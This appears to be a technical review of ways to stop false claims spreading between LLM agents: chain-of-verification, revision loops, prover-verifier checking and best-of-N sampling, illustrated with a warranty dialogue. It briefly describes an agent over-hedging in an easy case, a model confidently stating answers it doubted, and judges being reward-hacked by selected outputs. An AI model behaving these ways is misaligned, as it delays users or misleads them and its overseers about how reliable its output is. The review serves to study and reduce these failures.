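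Checking also removes correct facts. On the lists of people by city, the two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the right ones, a loss of right names that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. Biographies lost a smaller share of their supported facts. Multiplying the average number of facts by the score gives about 9.3 supported facts per biography before checking and 8.8 after, while unsupported facts fell from 7.3 to 3.5.

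The form of the question also matters. On the category lists, open questions gave a precision of 0.22 and yes-or-no questions 0.19. The difference is small and the test had only 55 items, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also saw that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

### A model confirming its own error

Later work explains why simply telling a model to check its answer so often fails. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models correct an error far less often in their own output than when the same error appears in someone else's text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts this "blind spot" at an average of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and *Self-Correction Bench* reports 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models evidently can correct their own errors, because appending the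 word "Wait" to their output cut the blind spot by 89.3%.

That trick requires the builder to write the first words of the model's next output. Anthropic no longer generally offers this to outside users for Claude Opus 4.6 and later models. A builder can still present the draft as another writer's text, and the comparison between own and external errors suggests this should help. For the same reason, the claims agent is better placed than the service agent to catch the mistake in turn 2, if someone tells it to check the message.

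### The four instructions in the CascadeGuard study

Cao and colleagues used verification prompting as a baseline for CascadeGuard. Their system prompt is much more demanding than a one-sentence warning that the context may be unreliable. It tells the model to

1. cite evidence, from retrieved passages in search tasks and from the supplied snippets in dialogues;
2. list the conflicts when sources disagree;
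3. state how confident it is, in a calibrated way;
4. try to falsify its current plan before settling on it.

The model writes three drafts and checks and refines each one up to twice, using at most nine calls per turn. The reported average is exactly nine, so either the model always checked and refined every draft twice or Cao and colleagues counted the maximum. Their count doesn't include a call for a judge to choose among the three drafts. On Persuasion-Conflict, the baseline had an unsupported-claim rate of 8.4%, compared with 14.0% for a single unchecked call.

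In the warranty dialogue, telling the service agent to cite evidence would catch the claim, because the agent has no text to cite. Telling it to list conflicts would not help, because no two sources disagree. Telling it to try to falsify its plan might help if that made it ask for the warranty. But the agent would be checking a plan that it can see and has just written, which is when the blind spot appears.

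Stating confidence is the weakest of the four methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* reports a manual analysis of 240 responses that supported false claims, in which 57% of the responses had doubts in their reasoning. Even if a model honestly says "the warranty probably covers water damage," the claims agent can still rely on that statement.

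### A prompt for the warranty case

The following version combines the separated steps of Chain-of-Verification with the rule about citing evidence. The first call receives the conversation and the draft.

> List every factual claim in the draft, including anything the draft takes for granted. Write one claim per line and replace pronouns with names. For each claim, write a question whose answer would show whether the claim is true. Do not state the claim in the question, and avoid yes-or-no questions.

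Each question then goes into a new call with the case documents, but without the draft or the conversation.

> Answer the question using only the documents below. Name the document and quote the words that answer the question. If no document answers it, write "not found". Do not answer from general knowledge.

The last call receives the draft, the claims and the answers.

> Compare each claim with its answer. Keep the claim if the quotation supports it, and do not weaken it. Correct the claim if the quotation contradicts it. If the answer is "not found", remove the claim or replace it with a request for the missing document. Add no new claims.

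Applied by hand to the draft of turn 2, the procedure should give this result.

| Claim | Question | Answer from the documents | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tablet is three months old | When did the customer buy the tablet? | The date on the receipt, three months ago | Keep |
| The warranty covers water damage | What does the warranty say about liquids? | Not found | Ask for the warranty |

The service agent would then write that the tablet is three months old according to the receipt, and that it needs the warranty terms on liquid damage before anyone decides on a refund. If the system can fetch the warranty, the agent quotes the exclusion in its second answer and changes its draft from promising a refund to refusing one.

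With two claims, the procedure takes five calls including the draft, and the two middle calls can run at the same time. Each additional claim adds one call.

In a multi-agent system, the most important rule is that unchecked messages must not count as documents. As with the detector, the model will otherwise treat a message from turn 2 as evidence for a claim in turn 3. The second prompt must therefore exclude what other agents have written as well as the model's own draft.

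### Checking from memory and from documents

Checking from memory can work when the fact is public, the model has learned it, and the error came from writing too much at once. The model can't check the shop's warranty this way, because it may know that many warranties exclude liquid damage but not whether this one does. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification without external data may confirm wrong answers in specialized fields. *PAVE* (2026) instead extracts evidence from retrieved text and checks whether it supports the draft, which also makes it easier for a person to see why a claim passed.

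But giving the checker documents doesn't make it reliable. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, asked models to judge presuppositions already labeled true or false. On questions built from Wikidata, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3 8B rejected at least 92% of the false presuppositions under every condition below, but had trouble recognizing the true ones.

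| Evidence available | True presuppositions accepted by Gemini 3 Flash | By Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 74.0% | 22.7% |
| Four retrieved passages | 67.7% | 44.3% |
| All passages | 66.0% | 12.7% |
| Web search | 76.3% | not tested |

The small model did better with a few well-chosen passages but worse with all of them. The supplied passages slightly hurt Gemini's performance overall, perhaps because it had already learned many of the facts and the passages didn't always contain them. Letting Gemini reason before judging the four passages further reduced its acceptance of true presuppositions, to 53.0%. It never accepted more than a third of the true presuppositions in questions about cancer, even with web search.

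These errors matter because most premises are true. Wang and colleagues labeled 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13%. If 13% of presuppositions were false, only about 37% of those that Gemini with web search rejected would actually be false. Both figures are probably lower in reality, since one question can contain several presuppositions. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% rate, simply answering the question scored better than every method designed to catch false premises. They note that false premises may be more common in medicine or law, which would make checking more worthwhile there.

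Much of the damage comes from treating unconfirmed claims as false. The prompt above has a separate outcome for claims that no document settles, in which the agent makes a request rather than a correction. If the checker wrongly returns "not found", the shop faces a delay, but the agent doesn't tell a customer that something true is false.

### A second model that challenges the answer

If a model is bad at finding its own errors, another model can question its answers. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call their version *prover-verifier deliberation*. The prover gives an answer, a one-sentence case for it, three to five subclaims that can be checked separately, and a short argument. The verifier sees these but not the prover's private reasoning. It can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest subclaim. After a challenge, the prover must defend the subclaim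 or change its answer. If the verifier reaches no verdict after twelve of its turns, the attempt counts as rejected.

The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Otherwise it can abstain and pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Its performance therefore has two measures, *coverage* (the share of questions it answers with high confidence) and the accuracy of those answers. Sedoc and colleagues tested the system on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

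| Test | Prover and verifier | Coverage | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | The same, with at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, one call | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
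| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

The first pairing uses about three calls per question and separates good answers from bad ones fairly well. When Sonnet plays both roles in one call, the accuracy of the confident answers hardly changes, but the system withholds many more correct ones. When the single-call prompt didn't require at least one challenge, Sonnet accepted its own answer every time.

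In the last row, the confident answers are worse than the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku knew too little to question the hardest answers and so accepted them. Even where the method works, repeated sampling can do better. Taking eight samples from Sonnet 4.6 and answering only when all eight agreed gave 91.5% accuracy at 72% coverage on GPQA. Both figures are higher than those for the version with a compulsory challenge, though sampling used eight calls instead of about six.

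All these tests used multiple-choice questions and gave the verifier no documents. The verifier accepts a claim when its subclaims are specific, checkable and consistent with each other. In the shop, a service agent could invent the subclaim "clause 7 covers accidental contact with liquids", which would be specific and consistent with the others, but only someone with the warranty could check it. The verifier needs the warranty text, or should at least reject any subclaim that comes without a quotation.

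### Hedging when the evidence was sufficient

Telling an agent to be careful can make it unhelpful in easy cases. Cao and colleagues describe an Overcooked-AI agent that is holding a plate when its partner asks whether to fetch the onion. The right answer is "Yes, please," but the agent says it isn't sure and will check, which delays the pair by three steps. Cao and colleagues report such over-hedging in 6.8% to 8.2% of episodes, depending on the benchmark. Those rates are for CascadeGuard, whose critics also reward caution, so they give only a rough idea of how often a verification prompt would cause over-hedging.

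Training may balance avoiding wrong answers against abstaining unnecessarily better than prompting does. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models on worked examples of self-verification but excludes the stages that contain hallucinations from the training signal. The trained models gave fewer wrong answers and also abstained less often when they could have answered correctly. In the same paper, small Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether two answers were consistent, so using a small model to save money on the comparison step is risky.

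A builder who can only change the prompt should test it on pairs of dialogues that differ in a single document. In the shop's case, one dialogue would include the warranty text and the other would omit it. The agent should ask for the text only when it is missing. If it asks in both dialogues, the prompt has not made it check whether it already has the text.

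## Revising a reply before it is sent

In revision, a model rewrites a draft to follow comments from itself or another model. Chain-of-Verification is one form of this. Only the last version leaves the system, so the claims agent would never see the sentence about water damage if revision removed it.

### The loop of draft, feedback and revision

The standard revision loop comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) and needs one model, three prompts and no training. With the first prompt, the model writes a draft. With the second, it gives feedback on that draft. With the third, it rewrites the draft to follow the feedback, and the new version goes back to the second prompt.

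In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis. The draft reply gets negative feedback for giving no information about the game, and the next version is more engaging. This kind of feedback is risky where facts matter, because a model asked for more information will usually supply some, whether or not it has a source.

A builder has to choose who gives the feedback, what evidence the critic sees, and when the loop stops. Self-Refine uses the same model to write, critique, and revise, and by default the critic has no evidence that the writer lacked. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the loop usually stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the output no longer improves. Neither rule guarantees that the last version is the best, so the earlier versions are worth keeping.

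### When revision raises accuracy

Suppose that a share $a$ of drafts is right. Revision repairs a wrong draft with probability $c$ and spoils a right one with probability $d$. The right replies after revision are the right drafts that survive plus the wrong drafts that revision repairs:

$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)c$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the change in accuracy, $(1-a)c - ad$. It is positive only if

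$$\frac{c}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose the share of drafts that are right is $a = 0.8$, and revision repairs a wrong draft with probability $c = 0.3$ and spoils a right one with probability $d = 0.1$. Out of 100 drafts, revision repairs 6 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.78. This happens even though revision is three times as likely to repair a wrong draft as to spoil a right one, because there are four right drafts for every wrong one. The same calculation works for support if $a$ is the share of drafts without an unsupported claim.

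*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls $c$ the recovery rate and $d$ the harm rate. It notes that the problem is especially relevant for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. At 95% accuracy, $c$ must be more than 19 times $d$ for revision to raise accuracy.

More rounds don't rescue a bad reviser. If $c$ and $d$ stay constant, accuracy approaches $c/(c+d)$ wherever it started. In the example it is 0.768 after the second round and heads for 0.75. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) mentions work by Liu and Meng that builds the same two rates into a model of repeated revision. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) examines the case in which revision never spoils a right answer. Accuracy after $t$ rounds is then

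$$a_t = 1 - (1-c)^t(1-a)$$

With the numbers above, that gives 0.86, 0.90 and 0.93 after one, two and three rounds. Preventing damage therefore helps a lot, even if the model gets no better at repair.

In practice $c$ tends to fall from round to round, because the remaining errors are the hard ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept correcting errors through the third round, reaching 68% and 61%, while a stronger DeepSeek model stopped at 20% after the first. The paper's explanation is that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, which are easy to fix on a second look, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. If that holds generally, a better model makes the condition harder to meet, because $a$ rises and $c$ falls.

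### Early evidence on self-correction

In the first careful tests, reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly: making 24 from four numbers, coloring a graph, and planning how to stack blocks, both in plain words and with disguised names ("Mystery Blocksworld"). In one version, GPT-4 criticized its own answers until it accepted one or ran out of rounds. In another, the program checked the answers instead and reported the first error. In a third, the program gave no feedback, and GPT-4 received the original question again, up to 15 times.

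| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Checker reports first error | Checker, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-4 was a poor critic mainly because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, and each rejection sent a correct answer back for rewriting. Self-criticism helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected only about 15% of the correct plans. The exact checker accepts every correct answer, so $d$ is zero.

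Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters as long as the checker is sound. This fits the results for three of the puzzles. In Blocksworld, however, accuracy was 60% when the feedback indicated only that the plan was wrong and 87% when it also identified the first error.

A shop has no exact checker for its replies, and the nearest thing to one is the text of the warranty. (Self-reflection without evidence is also a weak defence against claims that an attacker plants, which a later section covers.)

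### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Newer models repair more errors when told what is wrong, but their repair rates vary widely. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under many constraints, models received detailed feedback on each error. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors, every other model less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 only 18.6%. Extended reasoning helped some models and hurt others, apparently because the latter elaborated on the wrong approach. If 95% of a model's drafts were right and revision corrected 65% of the wrong ones, revision would raise accuracy only if it spoiled fewer than about 3.4% of the right drafts.

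In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily over repeated rounds of programming, while models without reasoning soon stopped improving. The models fixed syntax errors quickly but still struggled with logic errors. The shop's false claim is closer to a logic error, because misstating a warranty doesn't cause a crash.

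Vague feedback remains a poor idea. *CyberCorrect* (2026) reports that 22.7% of the corrections made by simply trying again left the output worse. Its system identifies the type of error before asking for a correction, returns to an earlier version if the new one is worse, and stops when the answers settle or start to alternate. It needed 2.1 rounds on average. Removing the part that identifies errors lowered performance by 7.4 percentage points, more than removing any other part.

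*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most optimistic result on unaided self-correction. Its method draws eight solutions to a mathematics problem and puts each through four rounds. In every round, the same model continues or rewrites the solution, criticizes it and corrects it. The method uses no outside checker and returns the most common final answer.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 58.0%, compared with 29.4% for a plain vote among eight solutions and 29.6% when a much larger reward model (a model trained to score answers) picked the best of eight. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved only slightly over the reward model's pick, from 81.0% to 81.6%.

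Most of the large gain came from something other than self-criticism. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique and kept the rewriting, the small model still reached 55.6%. Perhaps the extra rounds mainly let it finish solutions that it had left incomplete. Writing eight drafts and putting each through four rounds of three steps takes 104 calls, compared with eight for the plain vote. Bilal and colleagues matched the number of solutions but not the amount of computing.

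The analysis of individual solutions supports the older, more pessimistic findings. For some models and rounds, correction made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Voting hid this damage because the solutions that correction made wrong seldom agreed on the same answer. A dialogue system can't easily use voting in this way, since two replies to a customer rarely match word for word.

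Another danger is that a revised solution can reach the right answer through a false step, as one of Bilal and colleagues' worked examples shows. The answer to a geometry problem is 28°, which the solution gives from the first round. In the second round, the critic objects to a muddled step but proposes an equation that would make the angle −34°. The corrector ignores the equation and writes a new proof, which treats the wrong pair of angles in an isosceles triangle as equal but still arrives at 28°. Bilal and colleagues present this as a success, and the final answer is correct. In a dialogue, however, the next agent would also read the proof, so the false step could spread.

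### Finding the error before rewriting

Revision can do no harm to a draft that it leaves alone. Suppose a detector flags a share $s$ of wrong drafts and a share $f$ of right ones, and the system rewrites only those. If revision works equally well on flagged and unflagged drafts, the repair rate becomes $sc$ and the spoiling rate $fd$. With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, the reviser that lowered accuracy to 0.78 now raises it to 0.832:

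$$0.8\,(1 - 0.2 \times 0.1) + 0.2\,(0.8 \times 0.3) = 0.832$$

*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea by splitting revision into three tasks: checking whether the source document supports each sentence (*Detect*), identifying the faulty words and suggesting a fix (*Critique*), and rewriting the text (*Refine*). The paper tests whether each task benefits from using two agents instead of one, and from using two different models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) instead of two copies of the same model.

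Two copies of one model were no better at detection than a single copy. The mixed pair was slightly better than either model alone. On summaries of council meetings, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported sentences) was 80.2%, compared with 77.7% for Claude alone. Different models make different mistakes, so each can catch some that the other misses.

Detecting errors was the main difficulty. When Wan and colleagues told a single Claude agent which sentences were wrong, its critique identified the same error as the human annotator in 98.5% of cases. When the system had to find the sentences itself, the figure was 68.3%, mostly because it missed the error. GPT-4o graded these matches and was also one of the models being compared, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Adding a second agent made almost no difference to the final rewriting.

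Letting two agents read and rewrite each other's critiques didn't help, but having them choose the better of the finished critiques helped a little. The final method uses the mixed pair to detect, two instances of Claude to critique and two instances of GPT-4o to refine. An entailment model, MiniCheck, scored how well the source supported the results.

| Text | GPT-4o alone, all three tasks | Full recipe |
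|---|---|---|
| Interview summaries (MediaSum) | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| Council meeting summaries (MeetingBank) | 86.6 | 87.4 |
| Chat summaries (UltraChat) | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Long answers to questions | 80.1 | 82.0 |

These gains are modest. Dividing the work seems to matter more than adding agents. Asking GPT-4o to improve a summary without detection or critique lowered the score on two of the three sets of summaries. A builder with a small budget should probably spend it on the detector and give the detector the source document.

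### Revising utterances in a running dialogue

Chu and colleagues apply the same division of labor to their simulated village, where 25 agents hold 290 conversations in a day. Their method checks each message before the other agent receives it.

1. *Screening* looks for three kinds of trouble. It retrieves similar earlier utterances to catch repetition. It extracts short facts, such as "Giorgio, working on, mathematical patterns", and uses an entailment model to find contradictions with past dialogues. If the speaker mentions a third villager, a language model rates how likely the statement is to be invented.
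2. *Diagnosis* gives a language model the relevant past dialogues and asks how severe the problem is. For a statement about a third villager, it supplies that villager's details and asks whether the villager would agree.
3. *Regeneration* adds the comments to the original prompt and produces a new utterance, which goes through screening again. The loop ends when no comments remain or after a fixed number of rounds.

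Revising replies before sending them reduced the share of dialogues with factual problems from 24.5% to 19.0%. Picking the best of three candidates instead resulted in a share of 25.5%. Two human raters scored the last tenth of the conversations, where the most errors had accumulated, and their rating for factualness rose from 6.9 to 8.6 out of 10 with revision.

On 50 hand-labeled utterances, screening and diagnosis caught 88% of the problems, but about a third of the flags were false alarms. Chu and colleagues aren't worried about the false alarms, because regeneration doesn't necessarily introduce errors and the system checks the new version too. The argument is reasonable if the checks are good, though they can still miss an error in the new version.

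The evaluation has two weaknesses. GPT-4 judged the results using evidence that the screening procedure had retrieved, so it could easily overlook the same contradictions as the method. More seriously for spread, Chu and colleagues did not update the villagers' memories after each revised conversation, so every dialogue started from the original memories, including their errors. The experiment therefore shows that revision reduces errors in individual conversations, but not that it stops a rumor from reaching the next one.

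The shop would also need a different trigger, one that reacts to statements about warranties, prices and deadlines. The screening for inventions reacts to the names of other villagers, so it would miss "the warranty covers water damage".

Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems*, tested revision on conversations with people. They scored replies from 0 to 1 on groundedness, or how accurately a reply uses the facts supplied for it. Self-Refine lowered groundedness from 0.49 to 0.37 on FoCus, a dataset that requires both facts and attention to the user's interests, but raised it from 0.42 to 0.52 on conversations that depend mostly on the user's personality and interests. One would expect this pattern from feedback that makes replies livelier.

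The paper's own system has separate agents for facts, the user's profile and coherence, and a planner that chooses which agents to use and in what order. It scored 0.65 on FoCus, or 0.58 when the fact agent did not use a newer model. Human raters produced the same ranking, giving 0.79 to the full system, 0.57 to unrevised replies and 0.36 to Self-Refine.

Specialized agents may not be essential, though. A single agent told to check all three aspects also scored 0.58. When Jeong and colleagues had it revise factual replies repeatedly, its score dropped to 0.50, nearly as low as the unrevised replies' score.

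### Three models revising in turn

All these systems revise a reply before anyone else reads it, whereas in a chain of agents, each agent revises what the previous ones have already said. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects false claims by running 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and every earlier answer, then wrote an updated answer.

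A program extracted each answer's claims and compared them with reference facts, and a language model judged how plausible and well supported the claims were. The two results together gave a hallucination score between 0 and 1, averaged over the claims. Factual accuracy separately measured agreement with the reference facts.

| Chain | Hallucination score, first to last | Factual accuracy, first to last |
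|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 to 0.345 | 0.795 to 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 to 0.272 | 0.789 to 0.769 |

The agents removed hallucinations instead of spreading them, but their answers became slightly less accurate. Both results are possible because the two measures are not complementary shares of the same claims. If they were, they would add up to 1, but the first agent's scores in the longer chains add up to 1.21.

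Revising a reply can reduce both its share of unsupported claims and the share of reference facts it gets right. Suppose the reference lists ten facts. The first answer gives eight of them and adds four unsupported claims, and the last answer gives seven and adds one. The unsupported share of the answer falls from 33% to 13%, while the share of reference facts it gets right falls from 80% to 70%. An agent can produce this result just by cutting everything it is unsure of.

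Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found some of this cutting.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed as it was | 21.3% |
| The next agent weakened it | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| It got worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
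| It changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Correction was the largest category, so deletion doesn't explain the whole improvement. Weakening probably contributes to both trends, since adding "may" to a claim makes it less risky but also makes it agree less well with the reference. This table isn't enough to calculate both $c$ and $d$, because it has no row for true claims that stayed true, so the share of true claims that the agents spoiled is unknown.

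The averages for each model exactly match the averages for each position, which means GPT-5.3 always spoke first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The improvement along the chain could therefore come from revision or from the choice of the last model. A further test with all six orders of the three models helps to separate these explanations.

| Last model | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
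|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.769 and 0.772 |

GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it answered last. So a little over half of the overall drop remains when the model is held constant, and that part looks like an effect of reading and revising earlier answers. GPT-5.3's accuracy was almost the same in both positions (0.792 and 0.790). Most of the loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from the models that answered last in the other chains, and may not be a necessary result of revision.

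In another test, Jamshidi and colleagues removed components such as claim extraction and report that hallucination rose. But those components are part of the scoring, and the agents never see the scores, so removing them changes how hallucination is measured, not what the agents answer. The study also describes chains of five and seven agents and chains with deliberately injected errors, but gives no separate results for them, so it remains unclear how well such chains handle a planted claim.

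Retrieving documents for a single agent lowered the hallucination score less than the chain did, to 0.352, but did better on accuracy, raising it to 0.815. This difference matters for the shop because the agents can't check its warranty from memory. A chain of them might well delete the sentence about water damage, which would remove the false claim but leave the customer without an answer. Tests of a chain of revisers should therefore count the supported claims it keeps as well as the unsupported ones it removes.

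## Sampling several replies and choosing one

*Best-of-N sampling* chooses among several candidate replies instead of revising one draft. The system gives a model the same context N times, with some randomness in the choice of words, to produce the candidates. A judge scores each one, and the system sends the one with the highest score. The others never enter the conversation, so a false claim that appears only in them can't spread.

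### Choosing by score and choosing by vote

Majority voting also starts from several samples, but it takes the most common answer instead of using a judge. This suits problems with a short final answer, such as a number. For customer replies, a system could extract a decision from each one (refund or no refund) and count the decisions. If six of eight candidates for turn 2 say that the warranty covers water damage, a vote selects that claim, but a good judge can still choose one of the two that ask for the warranty text.

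*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares voting with a trained verifier on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using 32 samples per puzzle. When the samples included both right and wrong solutions, voting chose a wrong one 24.7% of the time and the verifier did so 3.1% of the time.

Voting across different models has the same weakness if they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which is what a perfect judge would have scored. (With only a few options per question, 15 models would cover most of them even by guessing.)

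### Perfect and imperfect judges

Suppose each candidate reply has a 0.7 probability of containing no unsupported claim, independently of the others. With eight candidates and a perfect judge, the chosen reply contains an unsupported claim only if all eight do. The probability of that is $0.3^8$, or about 7 in 100,000.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of clean candidates and 30% of bad ones, and the system picks at random among those that pass. If 70 of 100 candidates are clean, 63 clean ones and 9 bad ones pass, so the chosen reply is clean in 63 of 72 cases, or 87.5%. Generating more candidates doesn't change this share, because it adds clean and bad ones in the same proportion.

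Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of sending a clean reply, counting it as a failure when no candidate passes:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Here $a$ is the probability that a candidate is clean and passes (0.63), and $s$ is the probability that it passes at all (0.72).

| N | Clean reply, perfect judge | Clean reply, imperfect judge | Bad reply, imperfect judge | Nothing passes, imperfect judge |
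|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63.0% | 9.0% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 91% | 80.6% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 87.0% | 12.4% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.004% |

With the imperfect judge, sampling more than four candidates adds little benefit. At N = 1, the judge lowers the share of clean replies from 70% to 63%, because it rejects some clean candidates and there are no others to send. Iyengar found the same effect with programming agents, where filtering a single attempt reduced the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. Bad replies become more common as N grows, because the system replies on turns when it would have sent nothing with fewer candidates.

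Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad reply does. In this example, the system sends seven clean replies for every bad one at every N, so sampling is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad reply is less than seven times the benefit of a clean one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this trade-off on programming tasks, using incomplete tests as the judge. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free. For weak models, it could be zero if the harm from a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a right one.

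The best number of candidates was finite because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose 90% of candidates are clean on three quarters of turns, but only 10% are clean on the rest. The average is still 70%, but a perfect judge with eight candidates now finds a clean one on only 89% of turns, and the imperfect judge sends a clean reply on 78%. On the hard turns, three quarters of the replies the imperfect judge passes are bad.

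Real data look more like the case where problems differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B solves the average problem on a mathematics test 27% of the time, according to Iyengar. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### When every candidate shares the error

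A false premise in the context can make every candidate bad at once. If this happens on a share $q$ of turns, the share of clean replies can't exceed $1-q$, because a judge can only choose among the candidates it receives. With $q = 0.2$, the share of clean replies falls from 99.99% to 80% for a perfect judge with eight candidates, and from 87.5% to 70% for the imperfect judge.

The warranty dialogue crosses this line between turns 2 and 3. At turn 2, the context does not include any claim that the warranty covers water damage, so some candidates may invent this coverage while others ask about it. At turn 3, the claims agent reads that the warranty covers water damage. One candidate may agree, another may calculate the refund and a third may ask for the customer's bank details, but all three accept the claim. A perfect judge would reject them all and have no acceptable reply to send.

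An imperfect judge may do worse with more candidates. If it passes each contaminated candidate 30% of the time, independently, it passes at least one of eight 94% of the time. Its errors probably aren't independent when all the candidates repeat the same claim, so the true figure should lie between 30% and 94%.

Dialogue makes such contamination common because every candidate for a turn has the same message history, which grows with each turn. If each turn adds a bad reply with probability 0.125 and none are corrected, the history has a 41% chance of containing at least one after four turns. Not every bad reply will affect the next one, but $q$ tends to rise as the conversation goes on. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem within a single chain of reasoning, where answers read off at successive points agree because they share most of their history, so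 they can all be wrong when that history is wrong.

More randomness hardly helps. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) raised the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.7 to 1.0, and the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. Using a second model helps somewhat. Iyengar calculates that adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B on mathematics problems would gain five percentage points if the two failed independently, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

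Judges share errors too. In Iyengar's test of eight language-model judges on mathematics answers, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. On average, a judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, the 87.5% ceiling in the example would drop to 81%. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one made almost no difference, because it raised the acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine judgments improved results by as much as 4.8 points.

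### Over-optimizing the judge

So far the system has picked at random among the candidates that pass. Sending the highest-scoring one can exceed the 87.5% ceiling if the highest scores go mostly to clean replies. It can also do worse, because choosing the highest score also favors the replies that the judge overrates most.

Suppose the judge gives top marks to any reply that cites a numbered clause, and 2% of candidate replies cite an invented one. The chance that at least one candidate does so is 15% with eight candidates and 73% with 64. The model invents clauses at the same rate, but sampling more replies gives the judge more chances to choose one with an invented clause. Researchers call this *over-optimization* or *reward hacking*.

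Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, trace the early evidence, which came from reward models, to work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed the typical pattern on school mathematics problems. As N grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's score for the chosen answers kept rising. They also proved that best-of-N must eventually deteriorate in this way under some imperfect reward models.

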